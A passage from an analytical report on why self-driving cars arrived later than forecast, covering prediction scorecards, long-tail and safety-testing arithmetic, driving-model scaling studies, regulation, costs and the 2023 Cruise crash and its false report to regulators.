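| A profitable garage, free of people, where cars park themselves | 2023 | A garage in Stuttgart gained approval for self-parking in 2022, but people use it too | Right |
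| A driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco came close by 2024 | Too pessimistic by about 8 years |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Not yet | Holding |
| A major city closes a sizeable area to parking and human drivers | 2027, but by 2031 | No city has | Right so far, but 2031 looks too optimistic |
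| Most US cities do so in most of their downtown | 2045 | Not yet | Holding |
| A car programmed to choose whom to harm has to choose in a real accident | 2050 | Not yet | Holding |

The first taxi service has two dates because the 2020 scorecard lists 2022 and the 2026 scorecards list 2021. The prediction is wrong under either date if the suburbs of Phoenix count as a major city. Brooks thought they didn't, noting that Chandler is only the 84th largest city in the country.

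This is a good record, but the format of the predictions makes it look better than it is. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2021" counts as correct whether it happens in 2021, in 2060 or never. Nobody has built the special freeway lanes or plans to, so Brooks was right that they wouldn't exist by 2021 but apparently wrong to see them as a natural early step. He says he was a little too optimistic overall.

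His predictions are most informative for events that did happen, because he could have been too cautious about those. He did very well on ten cities. He named 2025 as the earliest year and it happened in 2026, which beats both Christiano's bet and the carmakers' predictions. He was far off on taxis with flexible stops. He expected robotaxis to start with marked stops, like buses, and to need about another ten years to move beyond them. Waymo instead limited the area it served, and soon let passengers choose their destinations fairly freely within it.

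Brooks acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032, but he declined to count it, mainly because people sometimes help the cars remotely. His scoring has since become inconsistent. When he judged his 50-city prediction in mid-2026, he accepted services with remote help, which was generous because it made his own prediction easier to refute. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, his only remaining defence would be that Waymo doesn't always stop exactly where the passenger wants, which is a real limitation but hardly justifies another six years.

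Executives did much worse by Brooks's assessment. By the end of 2025, 18 of the 20 industry forecasts on his March 2017 list had fallen due, and he judged that none had come true. He grades strictly, as his treatment of Waymo suggests, but a more lenient grader would still find most of those forecasts badly wrong.

### Who overestimated what

Some of the important forecasters were both enthusiastic executives and technical specialists. Chris Urmson was leading Google's self-driving project in 2014 when he predicted that his son would not need a driving licence on reaching driving age in 2019. That forecast was badly wrong, but after five more years of seeing how hard the problem was, he made one that was about right. In 2019, when he was running Aurora, he expected hundreds or perhaps thousands of driverless cars on the road within five years, according to Agrawal and colleagues. Waymo alone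 had 1,500 by May 2025.

John Krafcik, who ran Waymo, said in 2018 that a car able to drive in any conditions without human help (Level 5) would never exist. He still seems to have greatly overestimated how fast Level 4 would grow, as Waymo announced an order for up to 62,000 more minivans that same year. Many researchers also doubted Level 5 but expected Level 4 to grow quickly.

Christiano is right about the most famous version of the forecast. The idea that a car would be able to go anywhere by about 2020 came mainly from executives and headline writers, and neither Underwood's panel nor the research sources on Level 5 supported it. He is less right about how quickly driverless cars would spread once they worked. Nearly everyone who published a number overestimated this, including specialists without a product to sell, who expected tens of millions of driverless cars by 2030.

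Hindsight could distort this judgement in both directions. Brooks gets attention partly because he was right, and there may have been equally confident sceptics in 2018 whose predictions have since proved wrong. Overly cautious forecasts are also easy to overlook. The review by Agrawal and colleagues includes a 2022 forecast from the robotaxi developer Zoox that the necessary technology was 20 to 30 years away. By the end of 2025, Zoox was carrying passengers in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco in vehicles with no steering wheel.

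Christiano also notes that the people he knew who worked on self-driving cars were more doubtful than he was, and they were right. On AGI, the researchers he most respects expect it sooner than he does. If the lesson of driving is to trust the people closest to the work, it is a reason to expect AGI earlier, not later. However, the researchers' views are weaker evidence than the engineers' doubts. Christiano chose which researchers to respect, and people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it, whereas the engineers were arguing against the prospects of their own industry.

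## Why rare situations take so long to master

The uncommon situations that McKinsey warned about in 2017 make up what engineers call the *long tail*. Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they are common enough to matter.

Ed Olson, the head of the self-driving company May Mobility, gives the example of a rare situation in which a pedestrian is carrying a disco ball (Tech Brew, 2026). In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) published a collection of such scenes from Waymo's recordings, including a flock of birds and a falling scooter. They tested their search method on 6,391,012 miles of driving. Software picked out 6,888 of those miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what it found, or roughly one mile in every 3,000 of the total.

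Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four miles of rare situations. A fleet that drives a million miles a week would cover more than 300 a week, and Waymo's fleet drives several million. But these figures depend on what the reviewers counted as rare. Their categories included construction zones and cars cutting into the lane, which few drivers would find unusual.

### Why skill at common situations doesn't carry over

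Engineers train driving software by adjusting it to reduce its average error over a huge number of examples. If three examples in 10,000 are strange, the software could get them all wrong and its average error would barely change. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used recordings in which the car was simply keeping to its lane 91.8% of the time. Xu and colleagues note that on nuScenes, a popular set of recordings, a program can score well just by extending the car's recent path, without using the camera images.

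In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman compares training data to a record of a million lottery tickets. The record would probably contain no grand prize, even though that prize matters more than all the small wins. Severe crashes are likewise so rare that the training data may not include any, even though they matter more than minor incidents.

Training data can also lack things that are common in the world. Koopman's team found that an early recognition system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its makers had not trained it in rain or near construction work.

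Familiar things can also combine in unfamiliar ways. If someone at a junction is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round to "slow". Software that reliably recognises pedestrians, poles and stop signs could still confuse the two situations. Twenty yes-or-no features of a scene, such as rain, darkness or a nearby school, can combine in more than a million ways, so no developer can collect examples of them all.

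People often handle rare situations by noticing that something is odd. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down before he knew why. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash he couldn't see. A car could also slow down if its software detected a situation it couldn't handle, but learned systems tend to be overconfident in these situations.

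### The arithmetic of a long tail

Suppose that situations of kind *i* turn up at random, at an average rate of λᵢ per mile. The chance that a fleet has not met that kind after *N* miles is exp(−λᵢ*N*). The expected rate at which it still meets completely new kinds is therefore

*R*(*N*) = Σ λᵢ exp(−λᵢ*N*).

The term for a common kind of situation soon becomes negligible in this sum. The term for a very rare kind is small, but it hardly shrinks until the fleet has driven about 1/λᵢ miles.

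How fast the total falls depends on how many rare kinds there are. Nobody has measured the real rates, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Let the commonest kind turn up once every 1,000 miles, the next once every 4,000, the next once every 9,000, and so on without end. Then λᵢ = *c*/*i*², with *c* = 1/1,000, and after many miles the sum is very close to

*R*(*N*) ≈ ½ √(π*c*/*N*).

For comparison, a hypothetical world might have only 100 kinds of odd situation, all equally common. In both worlds, an odd situation comes up about every 600 miles, whether or not that kind has come up before.

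| Miles driven so far | Miles between new kinds, long tail | Miles between new kinds, 100 equal kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11,300 | 3,150 |
| 1 million | 35,700 | 8.5 billion |
| 10 million | 113,000 | Practically no new kinds left |
| 100 million | 357,000 | Practically no new kinds left |

If there were only 100 kinds of rare situation, the fleet would almost certainly meet them all within a million miles. But with a long tail of ever rarer kinds, the rate of surprises falls only with the square root of the distance driven, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as much driving. Karpathy says each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, but that could be true here only if each mile took a hundredth of the work it did before.

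*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives both patterns for a toy program that memorises everything it sees and makes mistakes only on new items. The square root comes from assuming that the rates fall as 1/*i*². A tenfold improvement takes a thousand times as much driving if they fall more slowly, as 1/*i*^1.5, but only ten times as much if they fall exponentially.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, put Google's test driving between 2009 and 2015 at about 1.3 million miles. By August 2026, Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles. Under the square-root rule, driving about 150 times as far would make surprises only about twelve times rarer.

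Real software doesn't just memorise situations. What it learns from a flock of birds might help it with blowing leaves, which would make progress faster than in the illustration. But it may need more than one encounter to learn a situation, and roads keep changing, which would make progress slower. The arithmetic can't predict a date, but it shows how progress could slow down even if people kept working just as hard.

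Engineers knew about the problem before the 2020 deadlines arrived. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warned that developers might never reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing whatever failed. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) called this approach the "fly-fix-fly antipattern", an antipattern being a tempting method that doesn't work. But most of the famous promises were already public by then.

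### Proving that a car is safe

A company could master the long tail and still be unable to prove it. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the death rate *F* was 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If a driverless car is exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is almost the same as exp(−*Fn*). To show with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, testers need so many miles that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

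exp(−*Fn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln 20 ÷ *F* ≈ 3.00 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. At the same pace, Waymo's 2026 fleet of 3,000 cars would need about five months.

By the same formula, a car as deadly as human drivers would have had a better than 98% chance of covering Google's 1.3 million miles without a death. Even Google's test record was therefore almost no evidence about fatal crashes in 2016, when Ford and BMW promised self-driving cars for 2021.

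The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Many good cars would also fail the test, since one with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for less severe outcomes and for more ambitious claims, all at 95% confidence:

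| What the testers want to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo's 200 million miles exceed every distance in the injury and crash columns, but none in the deaths column. Even the injury comparison needs care, because the human rates cover every kind of road and vehicle in the country, while Waymo drives only in certain places.

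*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised the RAND calculations for using the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact probability of a clean record. It does apply to the larger figures, but those involve dozens of deaths, enough to make the approximation reasonable.

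Proving that a self-driving car is safe is a separate problem from making it drive well, and it gets harder as the car improves because there are fewer failures to count. Strictly speaking, each major software update also resets the car's safety record, so the company has to argue that miles driven on earlier software still count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not simply "drive their way to safety". They recommended simulation and small public trials, and expected some uncertainty to remain even with these methods.

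### Practising on the tail

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* illustrates the weakness of random testing with one car following another. At most speeds and distances nothing dramatic happens, so a tester who samples ordinary traffic runs almost entirely safe cases. In simulation, the tester can make hard braking a thousand times as common as it is on the road, then count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. The tester can then estimate the real risk from far fewer runs. However, the tester has to know how common hard braking is on the road, and must have thought to test it.

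Waymo's software has driven billions of miles in simulation. Waymo (2026) describes a model that generates the images and laser measurements a car would record. A simulation can begin with a real event and continue with an invented one, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way. Engineers can also change the weather or the time of day by typing a description. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unfamiliar combinations but bets it won't be enough, because the generator has statistical limits of its own.

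Developers also search their cars' existing recordings for useful examples. Waymo uses a program called the Critic to search its driving records for poor decisions. Waymo says it then generates better responses, trains the software on them and checks the result in simulation before releasing it. There is some evidence that choosing examples works better than just collecting more. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which adding rare scenarios improved driving models more than adding random ones.

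Waymo argues that some situations appear only when the car drives with nobody ready to take over. The claim favors Waymo, which has the most driverless miles, but the reasoning is plausible. A safety driver who takes over early prevents an awkward situation from developing, so the engineers never see what the car would have done. If Waymo is right, companies can't discover some rare situations until they take the risk of removing the driver.

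### Avoiding the tail

A company can also avoid some rare situations. A taxi service that doesn't run in snow doesn't need cars that can handle it. With a detailed map, the car has information about permanent oddities, such as a confusing junction, before it reaches them. But the company has to deal with some of the situations it had avoided whenever it opens in a new city or starts driving in worse weather.

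Extra sensors help when a car has trouble seeing. Waymo told Axios that visibility in its training was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. Extra sensors are less useful when the car sees an object clearly but misunderstands it, as with the worker holding the stop sign.

When the software's confidence is still low, the car can stop or request help from a remote assistant. Stopping usually causes a delay rather than a possible crash, but it is itself dangerous on a fast road. Koopman sees the industry's use of remote assistants as an unspoken admission that it can't train for everything. Remote help works only if the car detects that it needs help and the assistant can understand the scene, which may take tens of seconds, and has the time and means to resolve it. Koopman thinks catching enough rare cases through training is "easily a decade away",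 if anyone can do it at all.

### Larger learned models

Waymo's early software used separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. Waymo now calls that design "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. Since about 2023, developers have increasingly relied on fewer, larger models that learn more of the task from data. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go furthest, with *end-to-end* networks that turn raw sensor data directly into driving commands.

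A large model might cope with a situation nobody programmed it to handle because the situation resembles something it learned elsewhere. One lesson would then reduce the danger from many kinds of rare situation at once, which a program that only memorises situations can't do. Waymo relies on a model trained on images and language to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision.

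Waymo combines the two approaches. It trains its main model end to end, so a driving error can lead to corrections in every part of the model. But the model also produces an explicit description of objects and lanes, which makes its plans easier to check. Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety standard at its scale, though Axios noted that rapid advances in AI could still prove Waymo wrong.

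Larger models may also be harder to correct. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Nobody has established why it failed, but he speculates that end-to-end learning is the cause, because engineers have to work out which new examples will correct an error instead of rewriting a faulty rule.

### Whether more data and computing reliably help

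Language models improve fairly predictably as developers add data and computing. If driving models do the same, a company can plan its way through at least part of the tail. Researchers usually look for a *scaling law* of the form

error = floor + *A* · *x*^(−α).

Here *x* is the amount of data, the amount of computing or the model's size, and α sets how quickly the error approaches a floor that more of *x* can't lower. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fits this formula to models that generate driving video, in order to predict a much larger model's performance before anyone pays to train it.

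The largest of these studies, Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), drew on 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers. The researchers trained 84 models to predict how the car and the road users around it would move over the next 11 seconds. The error fell predictably as they increased the computing more than a hundredfold. Their results imply that a developer with ten times as much computing should use a model about four times as large and nearly three times as many examples.

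For the same amount of training, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving is dull, so a model needs a great many examples to learn less common behaviour. Small models have the advantage of running quickly on a car's computer.

Because predicting movements differs from driving, the team also let the models control a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. They counted a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training increased, but the team cautions that the range of computing amounts was too narrow to establish a law for these failures. Every measure also fitted better with a floor, which might reflect a real limit on prediction or the team's limited data and simplified inputs.

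Naumann and colleagues, at the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities, got less encouraging results. They trained a simple end-to-end model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving and measured how far its predicted position three seconds ahead was from the car's real one. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours cut the error from about 94 centimetres to 91. They estimated how much more driving further gains would take:

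| Further cut in the error | Additional hours of driving |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,000 |
| 3% | About 29,000 |
| 5% | About 273,000 |

According to the fitted curve, even unlimited data of the same kind would improve this model by less than 7%. That limit applies to this model, not to driving in general. A larger version needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the accuracy this one reached with 8,192, so data and model size have to grow together.

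Naumann and colleagues tested a driving model in two simulated motorway scenes with hardly any traffic. The distance the car covered before leaving the road levelled off at about one kilometre after 256 hours of training data. They attribute this partly to the model learning by imitation. Human drivers correct small errors early, so their recordings rarely show a car drifting out of its lane, and the model doesn't learn how to recover when its own errors cause it to drift.

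The two studies differ on whether better prediction leads to better driving. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the connection because they compared models with different designs, but that doesn't explain the NVIDIA result, since Naumann's team kept the same basic design throughout. The results more likely differ because Waymo's models received a ready-made list of objects, while NVIDIA's used simulated camera images that may have looked different from real ones. However, altering the training images to reduce that difference did not help, so the disagreement is unresolved.

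*STELLAR* (2026) reports that object-recognition models improved with scale, but not as consistently as language models do. It attributes this to imperfect automatic labels and repetitive driving data. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) argues that a driver's actions alone provide little information, so developers could get more from each recording by also training the model to predict how the scene will develop.

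These results don't directly measure progress on the rarest situations. Waymo's study used 5.6 million miles of driving and NVIDIA's about 250,000, so a situation that arises once in ten million miles is more likely than not to be missing from both. Average error can also fall steadily just because a model improves at ordinary traffic.

Even grading a model on rare scenes is difficult. The usual method compares its path with the human driver's, but several responses to a falling scooter may be equally good, and leaving the road may be one of them. So Xu and colleagues had experts score three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10, and graded models by how closely their paths matched the ones the experts preferred.

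### Whether the tail caused most of the delay

Koopman defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represents, however common it is in the world. He argues that any mistake the car makes is by definition an edge case, unless the equipment is faulty. This definition is useful to engineers because it discourages them from dismissing failures as freak events. But it also makes the claim that edge cases delayed self-driving cars true almost by definition. Explaining the delay requires knowing whether the cars were struggling with things that human drivers would also find rare.

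For much of the 2010s, self-driving cars had trouble with common situations that city drivers deal with routinely. Google's cars needed help in construction zones in 2012, Cruise's prototypes struggled with traffic cones and double-parked cars in 2017, and Waymo's Phoenix service still avoided rain at the end of 2019.

No company has published a breakdown of how its engineers spent those years, so any estimate of how much each problem contributed to the delay is partly a guess. Ordinary perception and prediction probably took most of the time until about 2018, which somewhat supports Patel's suggestion that later applications of AI won't have to repeat all of the work. Rare situations and the difficulty of proving the cars safe probably mattered more afterwards, when the cars could complete most trips but their makers had to decide whether to remove the safety driver.

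The long tail of rare situations also helps explain why expansion remained difficult after 2020. As Koopman points out, more cars in more cities encounter more unfamiliar situations. Under the square-root rule, a fleet with a hundred times as much experience would meet a new kind of situation a tenth as often per mile. If it also drove a hundred times as far each week, its engineers would still face ten times as many new situations a week.

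## How far money, law and public consent slowed the cars

Shortages of money, permits or public goodwill may have caused some of the delay, and perhaps the cars were good enough years before people could ride in them. But the law doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since robotaxis should then have spread widely in the most permissive states by 2021. *Here at Last* (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the consultancy BCG, reports that Phoenix was the only city with a publicly accessible robotaxi service in 2020.

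### Permission and service

Texas has allowed cars with no driver since September 2017, under a law that also barred its cities from making their own rules. Arizona's governor explicitly allowed them in March 2018. California began to accept driverless test cars that spring, but a company needed further permits from two state agencies before it could charge passengers.

| Place and vehicle | Companies could charge for driverless trips from | First driverless service for customers | Gap |
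|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, taxis | September 2017 | Late 2022, Cruise in Austin | 5 years |
| Arizona, taxis | March 2018 | October 2020, Waymo near Phoenix | 2½ years |
| California, taxis | June 2022, with the first permit | June 2022, Cruise in San Francisco | None |
| Wuhan and Chongqing, taxis | August 2022 | August 2022, Baidu | None |
| Texas, trucks | September 2017 | Spring 2025, Aurora | 7½ years |

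In Texas and Arizona, companies had permission for years before they had a service to offer. In California and China, paid service began as soon as officials allowed it, so permits probably held companies back there for a while. Cruise ran driverless rides in San Francisco for nine months before it could charge for them. Waymo's employees began taking driverless rides there in the spring of 2022, but Waymo couldn't charge the public until August 2023. Permits may therefore have delayed Waymo's paid service by more than a year in that one city.

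Even in a permissive state, crash victims can sue and federal vehicle standards apply. Those standards assumed a human driver, and a manufacturer could get exemptions for at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Unless the rules changed, Ford couldn't have mass-produced its planned car, which had no steering wheel, in 2021. GM wanted an exemption for the Origin, a Cruise van with no steering wheel, and cited regulatory uncertainty when it shelved the vehicle in July 2024. A company could avoid this problem by keeping the steering wheel, as Waymo did.

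The law seems to matter more now that the cars work. In mid-August 2026 California approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento, San Diego and much more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles, and two months later Waymo was open to everyone in San Diego. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that the area in Waymo's state filings had grown from five counties to 18. New York still required a person at the wheel in 2025, so a company couldn't have opened a robotaxi service there however good its software was.

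### China's cheaper cars

Chinese operators had several advantages. Baidu said in 2024 that its newest robotaxi cost less than $30,000 to build. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that running a robotaxi costs 30 to 50% less in China than in the United States, and that approval usually comes faster. In BCG's survey of more than 9,000 consumers, about 60% of Chinese respondents were open to using robotaxis, against 30 to 35% of Americans and Europeans.

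Cheap cars and helpful officials were evidently not enough to put China ahead. Baidu began its fully driverless paid service almost two years after Waymo began its own in Phoenix. McKinsey's *Where to next?*, based on the consultancy's latest survey of industry leaders, put commercial robotaxi rides at more than 450,000 a week in the United States and more than 250,000 in China.

The comparison is imperfect because Chinese regulators were strict in other ways. According to Human Progress, they long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, though they have since relaxed the rule. Chinese taxi drivers also earn much less than American ones, so replacing them saves less. WeRide, a rival of Baidu, has expanded to Abu Dhabi. Another rival, Pony.ai, reported in November 2025 that its newest cars in Guangzhou were covering their own costs.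 This is the company's own figure and excludes its research spending.

### Trucks

Long-haul trucks might well have become driverless before taxis if the order had depended on money alone. A driver's pay is one of the largest costs of moving freight, and a driverless truck doesn't have to stop for the rest breaks that the law requires of human drivers.

Driverless trucks came more than four years after the first public robotaxis. Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat within weeks of its first driverless runs, at the request of the truck's manufacturer. The experts McKinsey surveyed now expect fully autonomous trucking to become viable in 2032, a year later than they expected in 2023. Their estimates of its development cost have risen by 50 to 60%.

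The most likely reason is technical. A loaded truck at motorway speed needs roughly 500 feet to stop, so its software has to recognise hazards much further ahead than a taxi's does on a city street. Finance also played some part, since several truck developers gave up in 2023 when they could not raise more money, but they had already raised a great deal without starting a regular driverless service.

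### The pandemic and the fall in investment

Waymo suspended its Phoenix service in March 2020 and reopened it that October. Ford blamed the pandemic when it postponed its launch from 2021 to 2022. Most developers probably lost some months of testing to the pandemic, but it can't explain the earliest failures. Four of the thirteen promises scored earlier in this report were due before 2020, and the companies had already missed all four.

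The fall in investment also came too late to explain the first missed dates. Waymo raised about $3.2 billion from investors in 2020 and another $2.5 billion in June 2021. At the end of 2021, when money was still plentiful, it offered the public rides without safety drivers only in part of the Phoenix area. Interest rates rose in 2022, which made investors less willing to wait for distant profits, and Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo that October. Waymo cut about 200 jobs in early 2023 and put its truck programme aside that summer.

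Scarcer money surely slowed expansion between 2022 and 2024. But the missed dates had given investors a reason to leave, so the fall in funding was partly a result of the delay. Investors returned once Waymo's service was visibly working, and Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October 2024. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the company raised a further $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion that October, its first debt financing.

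### What a ride costs

Alphabet, Google's parent company, doesn't publish Waymo's profits separately. It includes Waymo in a division called Other Bets, which took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. Some of that loss belongs to other businesses, but Waymo is almost certainly still far from making money.

Morgan Stanley estimates that Waymo's Jaguars cost about $200,000 each and its newer model, the Ojai, about $125,000, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*. At $200,000 each, the 62,000 vehicles in Waymo's 2018 order would have cost $12.4 billion, more than Waymo had raised from outside investors by the end of 2024.

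A rough calculation gives the cost per ride of the car and of remote help. Waymo (2026) reported that in February 2026 it gave over 400,000 rides a week with 3,000 cars, or about 133 per car. If a car lasts five years, a $200,000 Jaguar costs about $5.80 a ride and a $125,000 Ojai about $3.60. If each of the 70 remote assistants on duty costs $30 an hour, remote help adds about 90 cents. The car's lifetime and the wage are guesses. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas, so the true wage bill may be lower.

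Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis make a profit. On these numbers, remote assistants cost much less than the car, so his prediction depends mainly on other kinds of help being expensive. He reports that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open, a fee that could easily wipe out the profit on a ride.

In 2023 Cruise had about 1.5 support workers per car, according to *The New York Times*. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that remote staff assisted the cars only 2 to 4% of the time, Teslarati reported. At that rate one remote worker could in principle serve 25 to 50 cars, so most of the support workers must have been doing other work, such as cleaning, charging or recovering vehicles.

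Even for a fleet twice the size of Waymo's in February, the cars and remote assistants in this calculation would cost about $70 million a quarter, a small fraction of the loss at Other Bets. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from engineering, depots and preparing new cities. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that running a robotaxi costs more than $8 per kilometre (about $13 a mile) in some markets. They expect this to fall to about $1.30 a mile in the United States by 2035, and think an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 cars to break even on operations. These are a consultancy's projections, and the industry's past projections have been poor.

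They also estimate that starting service in a new American city costs $15 million to $30 million and takes up to two years. At that rate, fifty cities would cost at most $1.5 billion, less than a tenth of what Waymo raised in February 2026. Starting service in a city costs much less than building a large fleet there, which helps explain why Waymo has expanded its service area faster than its share of traffic.

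Cars also cost money when nobody is in them. Hubbard, using state data for the third quarter of 2026, calculated that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. If *e* is the empty share,

cost per passenger mile = cost per mile driven ÷ (1 − *e*).

The increase meant that Waymo drove 1.92 miles for each mile with a passenger, up from 1.70, which raised the cost of a passenger mile by 13%. Uber and Lyft drivers have the same problem, though less severely. California's air regulator estimated that they drove about 39% of their miles without a passenger in 2018.

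Hubbard suggests that Waymo's fleet may have grown faster than demand over a weak summer, or that cars were driving in new territory before service opened there. Another possible cause is a pause in freeway service that ended in late July and may have left cars in the wrong places. September was Waymo's busiest month yet in California, with 1.53 million rides, so the empty share may fall again. Empty cars also need remote assistance, since stops for it stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles while the number of rides fell.

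When McKinsey asked industry leaders about obstacles, they ranked high costs first and put regulation and liability in the middle. It is hard to tell from this ranking whether money now matters more than technology, because part of the cost comes from the difficulty of driving. Developers pay for engineers and test miles to handle rare situations and to prove the system safe, and McKinsey suggests that its experts may have underestimated that cost.

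### Public opposition

A shortage of willing passengers can't have been the main limit before 2026, because even if only a third of Americans would use a robotaxi, that is far more people than a few thousand cars can carry. Organised opposition was a more serious threat, especially in San Francisco, where firefighters complained that robotaxis got in their way. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the San Francisco City Attorney recalls that the city had asked the state to set safety requirements before letting the companies expand. The state allowed the expansion anyway, and the city had no power to stop it.

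Serious crashes have mostly set back the company responsible. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The governor suspended Uber's tests, but Waymo kept testing in the same metropolitan area and opened its driverless service there two and a half years later.

Fear of a public reaction may still have caused some delay by making companies wait for stronger evidence of safety. Robotaxis might have arrived sooner if the public had accepted machines that crashed as often as human drivers. It is hard to say how much sooner, because in 2020 no company's cars had driven enough miles to show that their rate of fatal crashes was even as low as that of human drivers.

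### Cruise in San Francisco

For a time Cruise was ahead of Waymo in San Francisco, where it began charging for driverless rides more than a year before Waymo did. Two state agencies license robotaxis in California, the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On 10 August 2023 the CPUC let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV told Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet. Cruise was also expanding in Phoenix and Austin and exploring services in Japan and Dubai. GM wanted it to bring in $1 billion a year by 2025.

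On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco against a red light stopped in the path of a Nissan. Its driver hit her and fled, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise (2024) released the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on what followed, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The Cruise car started braking a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either.

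Worse, the car then drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, with the woman underneath. Its lidar could detect only her raised leg, and the software misclassified the crash as a side collision. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull over after a side one. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it kept moving. It stopped only when one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others and the software registered a fault. Exponent wrote that an attentive human would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

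By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging. Staff met the mayor's office, the federal road safety regulator NHTSA and the DMV that day, and planned to show a video of the crash without commentary. Poor internet connections interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision.

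Cruise did send NHTSA the full video that afternoon. But its written report that day left out the dragging, and so did another report ten days after the crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) based the decision on findings that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. Vogt resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff.

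The law firm Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" but found no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. It had interviewed people at Cruise but not the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to obstruct or influence its investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* noted that Cruise paid a $500,000 fine, on top of $112,500 to the CPUC, a total of about what it lost every two hours in 2023.

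GM (2024) stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December 2024, citing the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. By then Cruise had made operating losses of more than $10 billion on less than $500 million of revenue since GM took control in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

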